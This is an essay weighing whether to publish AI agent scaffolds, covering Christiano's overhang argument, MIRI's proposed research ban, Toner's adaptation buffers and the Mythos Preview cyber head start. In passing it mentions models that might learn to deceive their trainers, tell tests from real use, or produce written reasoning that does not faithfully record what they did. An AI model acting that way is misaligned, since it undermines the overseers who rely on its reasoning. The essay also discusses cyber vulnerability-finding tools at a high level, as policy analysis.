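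Part of Christiano's argument concerns the overhang of neglected improvements, which he compared to dry tinder. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they invested only millions in agents, and agents mattered a lot to what AI could do, a small extra investment could later produce a large jump. If people find and use the easy improvements early, fewer are left for when investment increases.

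He also thought that agents built from prompts and scaffolds were unusually easy to oversee. An agent like AutoGPT works in written steps, which a person can read and object to. The model chooses each step largely by predicting what a person would consider sensible. A better scaffold also lets people reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, and he thought weaker models were less likely to learn to deceive the people who train them.

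His biggest worry for the next few years was that AI capabilities would take people by surprise. Developers who underestimate a model may guard its weights poorly, or wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use. He thought governments respond mainly to what AI can visibly do. He guessed that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. The people pushing AI forward fastest already know from daily use what models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from the acceleration it caused.

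One of these arguments can hold even if another fails. A commenter who doubted that faster progress on agents was harmless still wanted to share test results, because of the danger of surprise. Christiano agreed that either reason alone was enough.

### Half a day back

Christiano estimated that if better agents speed up AI by one day now, the world gets about half a day back later, because some of the easy improvements will already have been used up. Suppose AI would otherwise become very powerful on day 700 and reach some critical level on day 1,000. With the speed-up, it becomes very powerful on day 699 and reaches the critical level on day 999.5. The world loses one day of preparation before AI is very powerful and gains half a day between then and the critical level.

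Whether this is a good trade depends on how much more a later day is worth. If the world gets back c days, and each is worth v of today's days, then

net gain = c × v − 1.

Christiano thought any value of c from 0 to 0.9 was reasonable. The table gives the net gain in today's days.

| Days given back (c) | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
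| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

He valued later days more for two reasons. First, safety researchers will be able to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and many more people will be working on the problem. He thought a day of that work would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more. Second, governments do more as AI becomes more capable. He thought one day of policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected its value to double several more times. When v is exactly 2, the trade breaks even, which is roughly why he was ambivalent about speeding up agents rather than strongly opposed.

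The half-day figure depends on agents being neglected. In Christiano's analysis, speeding up all of AI by a day gains back no time later, and speeding up one area gains back more time if investment there has been low. Agents are no longer neglected, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell them and outsiders have built hundreds more. Publishing a scaffold today probably gains back less than half a day for each day of acceleration. If it gains back 0.2 days, a later day has to be worth five times as much as a day now to make up for the acceleration.

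Publication may also change very little. GPT-3 users rediscovered chain of thought within weeks, and Christiano doubted that such ideas depended on any one person announcing them. Another commenter thought the main test should be whether others would soon have done the same thing anyway. An evaluator who tries out a reckless agent in a controlled setting does no harm if users were about to build it themselves, but may do harm by building a better one that nobody else would have tried.

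### What happened to readable agents

The sharpest objection in 2023 was to the claim about oversight. One critic expected the field to move to end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for the final result and training determines how it gets there. He pointed out that AutoGPT didn't really work. He thought that if OpenAI wanted a good agent, it would train one and add only a thin scaffold, and that the result would be much harder to check than a chain of steps designed by people. He also predicted that written reasoning would become a less faithful record of what a model was doing.

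Christiano offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap answers, its written reasoning, and its work with tools would keep growing. He guessed that end-to-end training would add little.

The critic correctly predicted the field's direction. Since o1, developers have trained models to reason instead of relying on prompts, and Epoch AI roughly estimated that this training accounted for about half of the gain. In Ramp's tests, the strongest models also barely needed their own harnesses.

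But Christiano was right that written reasoning would stay important. Qwen4-Max, for example, still did much better at mathematics when it could write out its reasoning. Later in the discussion, another participant noted that models were still poor at linking several facts without writing them down. The critic answered that strange passages had already appeared in DeepSeek's reasoning.

An overseer in 2026 can therefore still read much of what an agent does, but has less reason to trust it than Christiano hoped. Training that rewards right answers doesn't require the text before an answer to explain it honestly, and OpenAI didn't show users o1's full reasoning. Christiano's argument still applies to prompts and scaffolds that people write themselves, but it gives much less support to publishing a method that a developer will then train into a model.

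### The case against publishing

A person who publishes a technique can't take it back, just as Anthropic couldn't recall the leaked source code of Claude Code. Criminals also get a published scaffold on the same day as careful developers. A criminal can try it that evening, but a developer may need weeks to re-test its models and add safeguards.

Christiano's estimates leave most of this out. He said he was writing mainly about the risk of AI taking control from humans, and he measured the harm from sharing techniques by how many days sooner more powerful AI would arrive. That is a poor measure when a technique makes an existing model useful for an attack, because the attack may do damage without speeding up AI development.

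The most developed proposal for limiting research comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

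Scher and colleagues call the research ban regrettable but necessary, because better algorithms would undo a limit on computing power. They cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and nobody would need permission to run it. Ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and they don't want anyone to have to monitor those.

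They worry more about sudden jumps than about the steady trend. The transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of about 7, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. They single out innovations that make much better use of inference, since these might come with little warning. The size of such a jump can be uncertain. For chain-of-thought prompting, a compute-equivalent gain of 9 would equal two years of progress at a threefold annual rate, but the lower estimates of 1.2 to 2 would equal only about two to eight months.

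Scher and colleagues would expect Christiano's alternative, in which society watches AI improve and adapts, to fail at least once. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in computer security, attackers may be ahead for a time.

### Whether a rule could reach a prompt

The proposed agreement would rely on three kinds of evidence to enforce its research ban, and a prompt might not show up in any of them. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, but almost anyone can try out prompts.

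Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used approved methods. An unapproved training method may leave traces in the code or the data, whereas a prompt doesn't change the weights. The agreement would also put any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Monitoring could expose a scaffold that needs enormous amounts of inference, but not one that works on 16 H100s.

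The agreement would mostly limit training and let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that if a model already exists that could cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. They want training to stop before anyone produces such a model. An overhang makes it hard to know when to stop, because a model that passes every test today may be dangerous with next year's scaffold.

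In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall an earlier attempt to restrict something that people can write down. The US government treated encryption software as a controlled export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. The courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This turned out well because encryption mostly helps defenders, but a method of attack short enough to print on a T-shirt would be just as hard to suppress.

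A ban could still slow organised work on elaborate scaffolds, which requires salaries, many test runs and usually an employer with something to lose by breaking the ban. But it would mostly restrict people who obey rules, including evaluators who might otherwise find an overhang before an attacker does.

Researchers could instead publish a result and withhold the method. The result alone can still help others reproduce the method, since the developer of OpenEvolve kept going partly because Google had shown what score was possible. Withholding the method would still delay them somewhat if it were hard to reconstruct.

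### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that dangerous abilities will spread and asks how to use the time before they do. She distinguishes the frontier from a fixed level of ability. Building the best model in the world costs more and more, so governments can watch the few companies that try. But the cost of any fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, falls quickly after someone first achieves it. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

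She calls the time available for defence an adaptation buffer. In its simplest form,

buffer = date the ability is widely available − date people can clearly see it coming.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, for example by keeping their newest models closed, and evaluators can lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous ability before anyone has it. Toner thinks the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because developers' own tests showed that their models were close to being able to do this. Governments could use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help the operators of power and water systems improve their security.

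When a new model brings an ability, defenders usually have months before everyone can have it, because somebody first has to train an open model with the same ability. AISI treats the months by which open models trail closed ones in hacking as "preparation time" for defenders.

A technique that works on models that are already public removes the wait for open models to catch up with closed ones. If a laboratory demonstrates a new hacking ability with a closed model in January and an open model matches it in June, defenders have five months to prepare. If someone instead publishes a scaffold in January that draws the same ability out of open models people downloaded the year before, attackers need only the time it takes to get the scaffold running, which may be hours or weeks if it is well described. Delaying access to new models doesn't help in this case, and forecasts are least reliable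 for scaffolds. Toner lists this possibility among the ways her strategy could fail.

Advance notice could restore some of the lost time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual practice in software security of waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix appears. Researchers who find a powerful scaffold could give model developers and defenders a few months with it before publishing it. The developer of a closed model could add safeguards in that time. Nobody can fix the copies of an open model, but defenders could use the scaffold to search their own systems for weaknesses. The notice period would end early if someone else discovered the scaffold independently.

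### Resilience before restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan put less weight on delay than Toner does. They argue that efforts to keep AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough in efficiency could defeat those efforts and leave a society that had counted on them badly prepared. They think governments should invest first in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source.

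*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical way to sort such measures. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, so that fewer attempts occur. It can train employees and let very few of them open sensitive files, so that fewer attempts succeed. It can also limit the damage from a successful attempt, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand. None of these measures depends on which model or scaffold the criminal uses.

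Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of odd inputs to other software until it crashes. For years, fuzzers have found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. They ended up helping defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems and paid for much of the development. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that teenagers could once take down major websites.

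The comparison is weaker for tools that also write the attack. A fuzzer's user still has to turn a crash into a working attack, which takes skill that most criminals lack. Defenders are also slower than attackers to adopt new tools. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works, and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended.

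Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all oppose trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce indefinitely. Toner wants limited delays so that society has time to adapt, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems may help in the short run. They disagree about how much a delay of a few months would help, which depends on what defenders do in that time. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves doubt that the US government is good at the patient work resilience requires, such as passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating agencies.

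### Mythos Preview and the head start

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic tested the idea of a head start. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software first. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The policy institute IAPS calls this approach "differential access" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

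A head start is useful only if the restricted model can do something that others can't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes discovering software flaws from writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

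The evidence on discovery was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws mattered.

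### Whether cheap models could do the same

If a good scaffold lets a cheap model do what Mythos Preview can, then restricting Mythos Preview achieves little, and publishing the scaffold matters much more. Fort makes roughly this claim in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, arguing that the advantage in this field lies in "the system, not the model". He works for AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws.

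Fort took software flaws that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the relevant code and gave it to eight small models. All of them found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest used 3.6 billion weights at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. A subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was much harder. Only one model worked out the whole problem, and another got most of it.

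The models were much worse at recognising safe code. Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. One was right every time, but three reported a flaw in every attempt. Fort takes this as further evidence that the surrounding system matters, since something has to filter out the false alarms. He also says he didn't show that small models could find and exploit these flaws on their own.

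*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, replies that isolating the relevant code is much of the work of finding a vulnerability. In the question about OpenBSD, Fort even told the models which part of the arithmetic to consider. Anthropic essentially asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability in a whole program. When the security company Semgrep gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities, none found either flaw. Most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

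The gap is widest for exploits. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control on 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. Fort asked his models only to describe an attack, and he accepts that the most inventive part of Anthropic's FreeBSD exploit may need a model of Mythos Preview's class.

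AISLE has better evidence from real software. Fort's follow-up, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, reports that AISLE's system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it, and that FreeBSD's security team confirmed them. This shows that a good system can find flaws Mythos Preview missed, but AISLE's system might not have found everything Mythos Preview did, and it isn't limited to tiny models.

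Anthropic sells Mythos and AISLE sells the alternative, so both sides have an interest in this argument. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, dismisses the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, but Schneier reportedly advises AISLE. The most reasonable reading is that scaffolds already give cheap models much of the skill needed to find flaws, while writing difficult exploits still depended on the model in the spring of 2026. If so, publishing a scaffold for finding flaws would have done little to help attackers exploit the flaws they found, at least until open models improved.

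### What defenders did with the time

Open models improved quickly. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was still well below the best closed models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step network attack, further than GLM-5.2 but well short of the leading American models' average of 28.5. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, on AISI's new simulated networks. The head start for that kind of attack had lasted about seven months.

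The organisations with their own engineers used Mythos Preview well. While testing it, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of fixes.

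Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. The backlog has grown since then. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in Anthropic's public records in early September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by November.

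These figures probably make the result look worse than it was. They come from Anthropic's records of open-source flaws and leave out what partners repaired in their own code. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the whole project had verified at least 129,000 flaws. The records are also incomplete. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) notes that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its ledger listed 202. Not every finding was urgent. Among flaws in the ledger with ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%.

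Even so, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic found during the head start were apparently still there when it ended. A longer delay wouldn't have helped much at a rate of 15 fixes in two months. Public fixes also carry a risk because they reveal where the flaws were to attackers, as the October experiment with GLM 5.3 and Firefox showed.

Anthropic offered qualifying customers' security teams, on request, the harness that it and its Glasswing partners had used. The harness maps a program, sends out several agents to scan it and sorts their findings. Cisco, one of the partners, published the specification for a similar system for anyone to use. This lets volunteers who maintain small projects use the specification without applying to Anthropic, but it also makes it available to criminals.

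The best techniques to publish may be those for repairing software. In three weeks, companies fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code using a tool that suggests repairs with Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.7. A scaffold that writes a repair, tests it and shows an overworked maintainer why it is safe would help with repair, the step that is holding defenders back. It would help attackers less than another scaffold for finding flaws would, though they could still learn something from the repairs.
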